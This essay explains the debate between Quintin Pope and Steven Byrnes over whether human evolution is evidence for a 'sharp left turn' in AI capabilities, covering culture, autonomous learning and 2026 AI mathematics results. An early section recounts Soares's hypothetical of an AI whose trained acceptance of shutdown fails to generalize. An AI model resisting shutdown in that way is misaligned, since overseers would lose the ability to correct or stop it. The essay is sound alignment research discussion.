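# Steven Byrnes's reply to Quintin Pope on evolution and the sharp left turn

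## The sharp left turn and Pope's case against the evolution analogy

The sharp left turn is a hypothesised point in AI development when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users want. A fast takeoff is a broader idea, meaning a rapid rise in AI ability whether or not alignment holds. People who expect a sharp left turn have often argued for it by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and then humans went from stone tools to spaceflight in a tiny fraction of that time.

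In April 2023 Quintin Pope argued on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that the human case gives no reason to expect anything similar from AI. Steven Byrnes agreed in the comments that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thought an AI could still make such a jump if it were capable of autonomous learning, meaning lasting improvement from running longer without new human data. He made his full case in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

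Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment, introduced him as a leading researcher behind shard theory, an attempt to find what AI training has in common with how a person learns within one lifetime. Byrnes trained as a physicist and does alignment research at Astera, a research institute, focusing on the algorithms of the brain.

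### Soares's claim

The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that some team would eventually train an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He did not think the AI would need practice at each feat, since humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicted that as the AI's abilities grew rapidly, its alignment would prove shallow and fail to keep up.

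He illustrated this with an invented company that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The company teaches them to let certain characters switch them off, stops them from strip-mining in Minecraft, and gets good answers from them on moral dilemmas. When one system then makes the turn, its training against wishful thinking carries over to the new situations, but its training to accept shutdown does not. Soares explained that many kinds of task reward the same habits of accurate and useful thought, so capable systems tend to converge on them. He said no similarly strong force pulls a system's goals toward the ones its makers intended. He added that he was not talking about an AI that rewrites itself, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

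Soares drew on evolution to support both halves of the claim. For the jump in ability, he pointed out that humans with machines beat every other animal on airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, and that the curves bend sharply when humans appear. For the failure of alignment, he pointed to inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Selection favoured apes that scored well on it, yet humans came to want food and sex for their own sake, and they invented condoms once they were clever enough to reason about fitness. Soares expected critics to say that humans stood out simply because they invented culture, and he declined to argue the point. Pope's post largely develops that criticism in detail.

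### Culture and the learning that went to waste

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) restates the analogy in terms of two nested processes. An outer optimizer shapes a learner, as evolution shaped the brain. An inner optimizer is the learner's own process of improvement, such as the learning inside a brain. In AI, the outer optimizer is usually gradient descent, which trains a network by making many small changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that hold its lasting knowledge. As Pope understands it, the worry is that gradient descent will build an inner process that improves far faster than gradient descent can improve the network, just as human learning overtook natural selection.

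He thinks this misreads what happened to humans. In an ordinary animal species, the members of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Within-lifetime learning therefore adds nothing to what the species retains across generations, which grows only at the pace of selection.

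Humans go through the same cycle, except that they pass on part of what they know before they die. Pope compares this to distillation in machine learning, where one model's output becomes training data for another. Much of each person's knowledge is still lost, but what is passed on can accumulate over generations.

Pope estimates that culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes. He conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. He also assumes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives about 120,000, which he rounds to 100,000.

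The calculation counts steps, so it gives a ratio of speeds only if a brain update and a generation of selection are comparable steps. Pope thinks this assumption is cautious, because the brain probably has the better learning method and gets more from each update. That isn't obvious, since a brain update may only record where someone left a bag, while a round of selection acts on an entire population. The figure of one part in 10,000 is also a guess. But even if a generation of selection were worth a thousand brain updates, culture would still be about a hundred times faster. The estimate would have to be too high by a factor of more than 100,000 for culture to lose its lead.

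In Pope's account, the human surge required no sudden improvement in brains. He holds that our ancestors' brains improved smoothly in size and efficiency, but that this made little difference while each brain's learning was lost at death. Culture allowed learning to pass between generations, which put a vast, wasted capacity to use. One commenter under the post doubted that the improvement was smooth, and suggested that meerkats with perfect transmission from parent to child would be perhaps 30% better at being meerkats. How much a species could achieve with all its ancestors' knowledge may have risen abruptly somewhere in the human line, and Pope's arithmetic has no bearing on that possibility.

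### Why AI training has no such reserve

The best way known to turn computing power into ability is to train one big model, and what it learns stays in its weights. No laboratory copies evolution, which would mean starting millions of small learners from scratch, letting each one learn for billions of steps, making a single adjustment to the design, and deleting them all. Developers do test ideas on smaller models first. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some aspects of performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

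Each new model does start from scratch, which looks wasteful in much the way evolution is. Pope replies that every leading model uses several times more compute than the one before it, so recovering the compute used on earlier models would add little. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much as the newest one. He also cites experiments with nested learning. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a well-known method, used 10 to 40 times more compute on its inner loop than on its outer loop, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

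One of Pope's supporting guesses now looks wrong. He doubted that OpenAI used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The companies therefore spent about three to nine times as much on everything else, including experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These figures measure dollars rather than calculations performed, and none is for GPT-4 itself. Still, final runs are a smaller part of the total than Pope supposed. His main point survives, because a factor of nine is far smaller than a factor of a billion, and developers keep the results of their experiments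 and use them to decide how to train the final model.

Pope illustrates his argument with a story about cars. Someone warns engineers who want to build reliable vehicles that future models may burst into flames, citing an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes exploded. The engineers find that "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from this about their own risk of fire, and they could easily learn the wrong lesson, such as putting armour between the driver and the wheels while neglecting the fuel tank. Pope grants that ordinary fuel tanks need careful design, and he wants the engineers to study those.

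Behind the story is a conditional argument. If we understand the mechanism behind the human surge, and if that mechanism is absent from AI development, then forecasters should stop citing evolution altogether, even as an illustration. To get a sharp left turn by the same mechanism, according to Pope, an AI developer would have to:

1. deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose own training objective makes no mention of human values, as the brain's built-in rewards make no mention of genetic fitness;
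2. give that inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power, roughly the amount of work that goes into finding improvements, than the outer optimizer has;
3. let the inner optimizer run with no supervision, limits or interventions from the outer one, as evolution does nothing to correct a person whose learning has gone astray.

Pope thinks this is a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about ability. But Byrnes argued in the comments that the world's AI developers collectively might come close to following it.

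The list covers only a repeat of the human mechanism. Another commenter objected that Soares had never tied his claim to gradient descent, and that it concerned what happens once a system can reason, reflect and deceive at a human level, however it got there. Pope answered that much of his post deals with gains from sources other than gradient descent, and that evolution offers no reason to expect a sharp left turn from those either. Both have a point. Soares's suggestion that capable systems converge on the same habits of thought does not depend on evolution, so he can still make it without the analogy, but he loses his only historical example of it.

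### Two routes to a fast takeoff

Pope describes two feedback loops that could still produce a fast takeoff. AIs might contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than human researchers do. Or AIs might deliberately seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. For example, a system trying to improve at bioengineering could rapidly gather and analyse biological data, over and over, and outpace human science.

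Both loops resemble culture in that the products of one generation feed the next. But Pope expects a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans, since neither loop would suddenly introduce a learner several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. A much smaller jump could still be dangerous. A tenfold speedup in AI research would be tiny compared with a factor of 100,000, but it would leave the people responsible for safety with a tenth of the time. Pope's better reason for reassurance is that researchers can already experiment on early versions of both loops and look for problems in advance.

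He also expects the gains to be less general. Advocates of the sharp left turn stress that human ability spread across many domains at once. Pope attributes this to humanity's long work of extending and improving its own "training data", part of which we call science, rather than to a small change in brain design. He thinks an AI would likewise need data from a new domain before it became competent there, and that it could get only so far by reworking the data it already had, just as scientific theory stalls without experiments. A sympathetic commenter wished Pope had hedged his claim about brain design, because nobody has observed that a small change there was not the cause.

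Pope considers the search for data the riskier of the two loops because models get their values and goals much more from data than from design, and a model that keeps refining its own data could drift away from human values. He still expects alignment techniques mostly to carry over. He is generally optimistic, and Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024) reports that he puts the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%.

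### Kulveit's objection

In September 2023 the post won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since changed its name. The contest drew 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes liked a crisp case for a conclusion they rejected.

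The prize prompted Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who had already objected in the comments, to write a longer reply. He disputed the claim that what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Young animals imitate and learn from their parents, and they also inherit chemical signals, symbiotic microbes and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing, and these neurons appear to support copying behaviour on a large scale. Since evolution has produced so many ways to pass on some of what a brain learns, Kulveit found it odd that a huge benefit from passing on more would have gone unexploited. And if passing on learning were enough to cause a surge, other species that learn from their parents should have had one.

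Pope replied that the animal channels are saturated. They carry about as much as they ever will, so each generation gets a roughly fixed advantage over what its genes alone would provide, and the species still advances only as fast as its genes evolve. Human culture can carry more with every generation, which raises the rate of progress itself. Kulveit disagreed that the animal channels are saturated. He argued that the brain mechanisms monkeys use for copying could probably handle far more than monkeys pass on, so the likelier explanation is that the drawbacks of passing on more outweighed the benefits.

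Pope's distinction explains why beavers have no cities, but not what lifted the limit for humans. Pope and Kulveit disagree about whether Pope's argument needs to answer that question. Pope thinks it doesn't, because the human surge required a large unused reserve, whatever else it required, and AI training has no reserve of that size. Kulveit thinks the answer matters a good deal. If the trigger was symbolic language, for example, it was more like new software than more data. A modem greatly increases what an old telephone line can carry without any change to the wire. An AI might find a comparable improvement, and it could do so suddenly. Kulveit is still sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, for or against a sharp left turn, because nobody knows well enough what happened.

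That is a problem for the conditional argument, whose first premise is that we understand the mechanism. Pope's narrower conclusion holds up fairly well. The human surge could have happened without any general tendency for inner learners to leap ahead, so it is weak evidence for one. His rule that forecasters should drop evolution even as an illustration would require more certainty about prehistory than he or Kulveit can provide.

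Kulveit also doubted that AI training is as free of waste as Pope believes. He suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to check whether the model had retained it. A commenter under Pope's post partly answered this by arguing that developers spent much more compute on training models than on running them, so even if a model kept everything it learned in conversation, the gain would be far smaller than what humans got from culture.

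## Byrnes's reply in 2023

Byrnes had rejected the evolution analogy two years before Pope's post, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. He disagreed with Pope about how abruptly AI might improve once it could learn the way people do.

### The 2021 case against the analogy

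Byrnes begins with an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. Gradient descent, the outer algorithm, keeps editing an inner algorithm that takes the screen as input and picks moves, much as natural selection edited the brain. The parallel suggests that developers could get AGI by running a huge automated search, without understanding how the result works.

Byrnes argued that the analogy with evolution holds only under three conditions. First, people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so even the programmers can't tell how the inner algorithm learns. Third, the inner algorithm is an AGI by itself, just as a person can answer a question without further evolution. He thought AGI might well arrive with only two of these conditions met. Developers often search automatically for the best settings, such as the number of layers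 in a network, but people still design the learning method and know its principles.

Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write to build and train the Pac-Man player, with evolution in the role of the programmers. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to the training run, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained player.

Part of Byrnes's case is historical. Engineers who wanted machines with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics and tested their designs, rather than breeding generations of random machines. People also invented all the familiar learning algorithms directly. Byrnes thinks they had good reason to, because automated search is the best way to produce algorithms that are extremely complicated but need little compute to run. An image classifier, for example, has to capture what trucks look like and can run thousands of times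 a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so searching through them is very slow.

Searching for a brain-like learner would be slower still. Byrnes expects that one trial would take weeks or months, perhaps more than a year, if each candidate had to build a common-sense picture of the world from nothing, as a child does. Programmers would work out what went wrong in each trial and change the code rather than let the search run for decades. They could instead search for a system that starts out knowing a great deal and can also keep learning, but these aims compete. A system that already knows what is in a biology textbook has less to gain from learning how to study one. Developers would also have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, once in the algorithm that builds knowledge during training and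 again in the algorithm that builds it afterwards.

Byrnes's last argument is that an AGI found by blind search would be inefficient. He expected it to run many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) slower than one that people had designed. A large network can imitate almost any computation, but often inefficiently. For example, a network that sorted lists by multiplying matrices would be far slower than ordinary sorting code. A commenter replied that with a well-chosen network the slowdown should be much less than a factor of ten, but neither Byrnes nor the commenter offered a measurement.

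GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was a harder case for Byrnes. Several commenters pointed out that it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that came from gradient descent and that nobody had designed. Byrnes granted that GPT-3 learns in some sense, but he didn't think it could keep expanding its knowledge, if only because its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, is finite. If models of this kind did lead to AGI, he expected it to be because developers kept updating their weights while the models were in use. He had in mind a machine that could finish the second half of a hard problem only because of what it learned in the first half.

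### AlphaZero and the mathematicians

Byrnes came back to this idea in his main comment on Pope's post. He pointed to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its weights improved the longer it trained. Similarly, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody has given them new data. Byrnes saw no limit to what they could discover this way.

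He argued that the language models of 2023 had no such ability. Developers could train a model on the same text repeatedly, but the gains soon levelled off. They could also train it on its own answers, using a method from Huang and colleagues, but Byrnes expected the model to go badly wrong if this were repeated endlessly. He declined to speculate in public about what would solve the problem. More scale might be enough, or it might take changes to the whole system or a different kind of AI. He expected someone to solve it eventually.

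Byrnes proposed that moment as another possible start for a fast takeoff. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope had predicted that an AI takeoff would be less abrupt than the human surge, easier to navigate and less general. Byrnes doubted that any of these predictions would hold for autonomous learning. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its type to work, and it became superhuman after days of training. He also presumed that a stable method of autonomous learning would help in every subject.

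AlphaZero is better evidence of fast learning than of general ability, since it only played board games. It went from random moves to superhuman play in one short training run, but other programs were already beating the best humans at chess and Go, so the world's best play improved far less suddenly than AlphaZero's own. A general system that learned as quickly would be most dangerous if it also far surpassed every earlier AI.

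Pope replied that autonomous learning requires a system to be better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. In a later comment he described the process as a loop:

1. Developers train a model on some data, so that its outputs have roughly the range of quality found there.
2. They draw many outputs from it and keep those that a judge scores highly. The judge might be another model, a person, or a program that runs a piece of code and checks the result.
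3. They train a new model on the outputs they kept, and repeat.

The loop keeps raising ability for as long as the judge's scores track real quality. In most fields the scores eventually stop tracking quality, and the gains stop. Chess is an extreme exception, because the rules always settle who won. Even in chess, a program can look strong by beating a weak opponent, so developers test each version against many earlier ones. Proofs in pure mathematics are also fairly easy to check. Pope thought Byrnes's two examples worked so well because of this ease of checking. No one has a comparable test for scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies.

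Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) treats this point as important but makes one correction. Mowshowitz thinks it matters whether a system can tell useful outputs from useless ones at all, not whether it finds judging easier than producing. Pope's own loop supports this, because a judge that picked the better output only slightly more often than chance would still raise the average for a while.

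Pope's reply narrows Byrnes's scenario but doesn't rule it out. A fast, general jump in capabilities would need a judge that is reliable across many subjects, and neither of Byrnes's examples shows where that judge would come from.

### One inefficiency among many

Another commenter denied that autonomous learning deserved special attention. Most training in 2023 relied on examples with known answers, such as the next word in human-written text. Developers will keep using such text as long as they have plenty of it and get more from it per unit of computing power than from autonomous learning.

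The commenter argued that for a sudden jump to happen, text would have to run short and years would have to pass before anyone found a way for AI to learn without it. Someone would then have to find a method that works very well before anyone had found one that works tolerably, suddenly giving developers the benefit of 100 times more computing power. One could tell the same story about any other part of AI, such as a better network design. Either version depends entirely on a sudden, large improvement in algorithms, and the commenter thought the evidence pointed against such improvements.

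The commenter also did not think autonomous learning was far off. In their view, developers could already have a language model pose and prove theorems, and it would get better at some kinds of mathematics without a clear limit, though much more slowly than people do. The commenter guessed, with great uncertainty, that autonomous learning would need less than 100 times as much computing power as ordinary training, and perhaps only five times as much.

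Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose you have a week to come up with a good new experiment in AI. You could read AI papers and textbooks in random order, spending exactly one second on each word, or you could use the week however you liked, following promising threads, rereading confusing passages and stopping to think. Byrnes found it extremely obvious that you would make far more progress in the free week.

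The commenter agreed, and accepted that human-style learning could be explosive. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could have a much larger memory and a much longer life. Reading ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at one a second would take about 317,000 years. If AI went straight from the methods of 2023 to learning like that, the commenter expected an extremely fast takeoff. But the commenter thought the best way to get new experiments out of the AIs of 2023 was to use most of the computing power for predicting text and a little for refining the result. Weak forms of self-directed learning already existed, and the commenter expected them to improve steadily as models became smarter.

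Byrnes and Pope both thought the gains from better learning could be enormous, but they disagreed about whether the first version to work would already work well. The week-of-study example can't settle that, because it compares two ways of using a mind that already knows how to study. It shows how much learning could improve, but not how quickly AI would get there.

A separate comment under Pope's post gave a reason to expect a threshold. The commenter imagined making computer copies of themselves at age 12 and giving them 1,000 years to read the entire internet. The copies would probably produce little of value. Copies made at 19 might also fail, but they would have some chance of producing something extremely useful, because they might plan well enough to choose what to learn and build on it. An AI that crossed a similar threshold could suddenly get much more out of everything it had already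 read. Someone replied that developers could make the jump more gradual by using earlier AIs to filter or write the training data, which would give later models much of the benefit in advance. That seems right if the earlier AIs can already tell good material from bad, but they might not gain that skill until they cross the threshold.

Slow experiments could also limit a fast-thinking AI. One commenter imagined an AI that chooses an experiment in an hour, with a 75% chance of success, and a person who takes a week, with a 50% chance. If the experiment is a three-week training run, the AI has its result after about 21 days and the person after 28. Taking the success rates into account, the AI is only twice as productive. But this assumes one experiment at a time, and with enough computing power, an AI that has a good idea every hour could test many at once.

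### Weights and context windows

Someone else suggested that language models could already get most of the benefit by looking things up and reasoning step by step. Byrnes replied that this described using a model, while he was talking about learning. He said that a week of study makes him permanently smarter, whereas adding text to a context window doesn't change the model's weights. He compared relying on the context window to trying to teach someone chemistry from scratch in ten minutes. Nothing you could show them in that time would give them a deep understanding, and a group of their clones would do no better.

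The commenter who had called autonomous learning one inefficiency among many answered that developers can usually turn the results of such reasoning into lasting knowledge by training the model on them, though this might not work for learning how to learn. If developers can do this, the boundary matters less than Byrnes suggested, because what a model works out in its context window could be in its weights after the next round of training. Someone would still have to make sure those results were worth keeping, which was Pope's concern.

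Pope's view of the limits of context windows was close to Byrnes's. In another exchange under the post, he estimated that models learn from a prompt about as fast as from gradient descent, give or take a factor of ten. But prompts mostly help in situations like those a model has already seen. A model trained only on text is very bad at classifying images from a few examples in its prompt, but developers can train it to handle images well. Pope therefore thought learning from context alone was unlikely to cause an explosion in general ability.

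Byrnes did not think that every improvement in how weights change would be progress toward autonomous learning. A commenter worried about the forward-forward algorithm, a training method that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had modelled partly on sleep. Byrnes saw it as another way to adjust weights once the right answer is known, and said it might at best speed up training.

### The whole field as the outer optimizer

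Byrnes's second comment addressed Pope's conditions for repeating the human surge, which require a developer to let a vastly more powerful inner optimizer run unchecked. Byrnes thought the world as a whole might meet the conditions even if no single developer did. In his version, each new training run is an inner optimizer, often with an objective unrelated to human values, such as predicting text or beating a benchmark. The outer optimizer is competition, in which other developers copy, and funders back, whoever does best on benchmarks. Competition has billions of times less optimization power than the training runs. At least some developers let those runs go unchecked. Somebody watches the error rate fall, but thorough safety tests often happen only after the run is over.

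Byrnes said the argument might depend on two questions. The first was whether people who ignore the risks would have influence, and he named Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects the idea that AI threatens human survival. The second was whether one group's training run could produce important new abilities. He thought it could, through a better algorithm, autonomous learning, or grokking, in which a network that seemed only to have memorised its examples suddenly learns the general rule.

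Pope replied that he didn't expect any developer to suddenly get five to nine orders of magnitude more computing power than all the others before it. He added that nobody should want an AI to share the "values" of this outer optimizer, because the AI would then care about benchmark scores or funding. Byrnes called the remark about computing power a strawman, saying he had named three much more plausible causes that didn't require such a jump. Pope then clarified that his post was mainly about whether evolution is evidence, and that sudden jumps from other causes, such as those Byrnes listed, were more likely. He said he had meant only that the human mechanism included a leap of that size in usable optimization power, and he edited his first reply to say so.

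Pope made an important but limited concession to Byrnes. He ranked the other causes above a repeat of the human surge but gave no probability for them. Byrnes was now relying on causes unrelated to evolution, so he did not refute the claim in Pope's title.

Byrnes's argument that the field meets Pope's conditions fits the wording of Pope's list better than the reasoning behind it, because the list leaves out the wasted learning behind the human surge. AI companies already copy one another's methods and train new models on the output of old ones, so there is no comparable store of wasted learning for competition to put to use.

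Pope later objected more generally to putting programmers in evolution's place. Replying to Mowshowitz, Pope argued that programmers choose a training method for reasons very different from whatever led natural selection to the brain's, so one case is a poor guide to the other. He also put his main argument in terms of probability. Let *S* be the human surge and *G* some general tendency for inner learners to leap ahead. Bayes's rule gives the odds on *G* after we learn of the surge:

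P(*G* | *S*) / P(not *G* | *S*) = [P(*S* | *G*) / P(*S* | not *G*)] × [P(*G*) / P(not *G*)]

As Pope reads Soares, the surge was almost certain if the tendency exists and almost impossible if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is huge and the surge is strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thinks the surge was almost certain either way, because so much learning was being lost, so the ratio is about one and the surge barely changes the odds.

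"Almost certain" is hard to reconcile with what Pope told Kulveit. He called the wasted learning necessary for the surge but not sufficient, and listed other things that probably mattered, such as a favourable environment and a brain that pays attention to other members of the species. Suppose that, because of these other requirements, a surge had only a one in three chance of happening without the general tendency but was certain with it. The surge would then triple the odds that the tendency exists. If the tendency needed the same favourable conditions, the surge would raise those odds by less.

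Mowshowitz argued that the ratio can't be exactly one. If civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, with people working mostly to pass on their genes, everyone would have counted that against a sharp left turn. He concluded that the actual history must count at least slightly in favour of a sharp left turn. The argument holds if a gradual history would have been evidence against it, but the effect could be tiny.

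### Long chains of thought

Developers later began training language models to reason at length before answering, a process called chain of thought. A commenter returned to Pope's post to ask whether this made evolution a decent analogy after all, since a model working through an extremely long chain of thought on a hard problem seemed to meet all three of Pope's conditions.

Another commenter, not Pope, saw two differences between a chain of thought and an organism's life. Developers can adjust a model's weights according to what it wrote in the chain, while evolution can't encode what an animal saw in its offspring's genes. Developers also don't reset the model to a blank state after each chain, so it keeps what it has learned about human values.

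The commenter expected the first difference to fade, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem and developers would probably move to reasoning that people can't read. The commenter also thought that training on the content of the chains was a bad idea, although half of this defence depends on it.

Pope's account of the human surge suggests a better answer. Training stores what worked in earlier chains in the weights, and the next chain starts from there, so little lost learning accumulates. But this also helps Byrnes's case, because a model that attempts problems, has its answers checked and trains on the successful attempts can improve its weights without new human solutions. In 2023, Byrnes said language models basically couldn't do that.

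## Whether AI can keep learning without an outside check on its ideas

Pope replied to Byrnes in 2023 that an AI can keep improving only if something recognises its good outputs, and that reliable checks of this kind are rare outside games and proofs. In his January 2025 essay, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes answered that people make progress without such a check. They can often tell whether an idea makes sense by thinking about it, and he expects some future AI to do the same.

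### Three ingredients of progress

Byrnes thinks open-ended progress needs generation, selection and accumulation. Someone has to produce ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. In evolution, mutation produces variety, survival and reproduction select from it, and genomes store the result. A community that produced and remembered plenty of ideas but couldn't tell good from bad would soon be building on bad ones.

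Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture covers only generation. That seems a little harsh, because passing knowledge down is a form of accumulation, and Pope's arithmetic depends on it. But the account does leave out selection. Pope estimated how much of what people learn survives in culture, and a superstition can survive as easily as a cure, so his estimate doesn't explain why so much of what people passed down was worth having.

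### Evidence and discernment

Byrnes describes two ways people select ideas. They can test an idea against new evidence, for instance by running an experiment or putting a product on sale. They can also use what he calls discernment, which means judging without new evidence whether an idea is plausible and fits what they already know.

Byrnes's main example is mathematics with and without a proof checker, a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the steps before it. With a checker as the judge in Pope's loop, an AI can improve by proposing thousands of proofs, even if it can't tell which are good. But people did mathematics for thousands of years before proof checkers existed, by reading one another's arguments and noticing when a step didn't follow. They also decided which definitions were useful and which theorems were worth proving, which a proof checker can't do.

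Discernment sometimes fails. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found the mistake, also without a machine. Discernment can be slow and unreliable and still advance a field, as long as people keep checking one another.

Pope holds that an AI needs new data from a domain to advance in it, and that theory stalls without experiments. This is clearly right about much of science. For example, nobody can discover a drug's side effects by reasoning alone. But mathematics is a counterexample unless a proof checker's verdict counts as new data. If it does count, then noticing your own mistake probably does too, and the rule excludes very little.

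The history of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, also counts against a strict version of Pope's rule. In June 2025 Byrnes noted that confusion about the subject was widespread for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He used the example to make a different point, that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. But researchers in those decades had plenty of data, and needed a better idea and the ability to recognise it.

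A weaker version of Pope's view is harder to dismiss. People get much of their discernment from outside checks. Mathematics students spend years having their mistakes corrected, and physicists learn from experiments which kinds of theory tend to fail. An AI might likewise need outside checks to develop its discernment, and then manage without them for a while. The disagreement would be about how long that discernment stays reliable, and how far it extends beyond the subjects where the AI acquired it.

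Byrnes didn't think the models of January 2025 had all three ingredients to any significant degree. He pointed out that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. He also thought the transition to AI that has them would probably happen more gradually than in a single training run. This brought his view closer to that of the commenter who had argued in 2023 that some method of autonomous learning would work tolerably before any worked well.

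### Famous problems in 2026

His remark about conjectures soon needed updating. In May 2026 Physics World reported that OpenAI had used AI to disprove the planar unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about 80 years earlier. A language model had also solved an Erdős problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. Earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had relied on standard techniques, but this model departed from the usual probabilistic approach and gave a correct proof in less than a page. A mathematician can check a proof that short by reading it, so the outside check doesn't have to be a program.

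Work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, depended far more on software. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attempt on it by its language model Claude. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed but had made the first major advance by an AI on the distribution of primes. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from the same month, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

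The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Within a day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several proof checkers. Alpöge published a four-page note but no conventional paper, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Mathematicians could therefore be confident in the result before anyone had followed the whole argument. They still had to check that the Lean statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

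Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it leads toward the desired proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is fairly good evidence that a language model can contribute discernment in mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can succeed without a person's discernment.

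Models can also produce mathematics far faster than they can judge it. In the first round of First Proof, a test of AI on research-level problems, the models together solved perhaps eight. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the models also produced thousands of pages of garbage. They cited published results as if these were stronger than they are, or buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. A proof checker catches such errors, which a human reader would otherwise have to find.

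Other mathematicians can now build on the Riemann proof because Lean lets them use a verified theorem in new proofs. But a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Whatever Claude worked out along the way would last in the Lean code, but it would become part of a Claude model's weights only if Anthropic later trained that model on it.

### Research tasks and research judgment

AI research is a harder test than mathematics because much of it has no proof checker. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks assigned by researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

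Many of these tasks have some outside check. Engineers can run serving code and time it, and they can usually find out later whether an alarm about a training run was justified. Yet the agents did much worse at the serving code, so having a check evidently doesn't make a task easy. The researchers also chose the tasks, and choosing tasks is a large part of research judgment. The rise since March doesn't show that any agent learned on the job, because OpenAI could have switched to newer models.

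Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment more directly in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score within about five points of 50% roughly two times in three. The best model's 60% is therefore only modest evidence of any skill, and a score a little below chance could be bad luck. The labels are also expert opinions, not records of which proposals would have succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the experts would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them. Even so, if discernment carried over easily between subjects, models that can help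 prove the Riemann hypothesis should do better than this. The result favours Pope's view that gains depend on a reliable judge in each field. Answering the questions didn't change the models' weights, so the test measures judgment they already had.

### What stays in the weights

By 2025 researchers were using the term "continual learning" for the problem that AI models don't lastingly improve as they are used. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve in the next few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observed in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still mostly treated the problem as one of managing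 a model's context.

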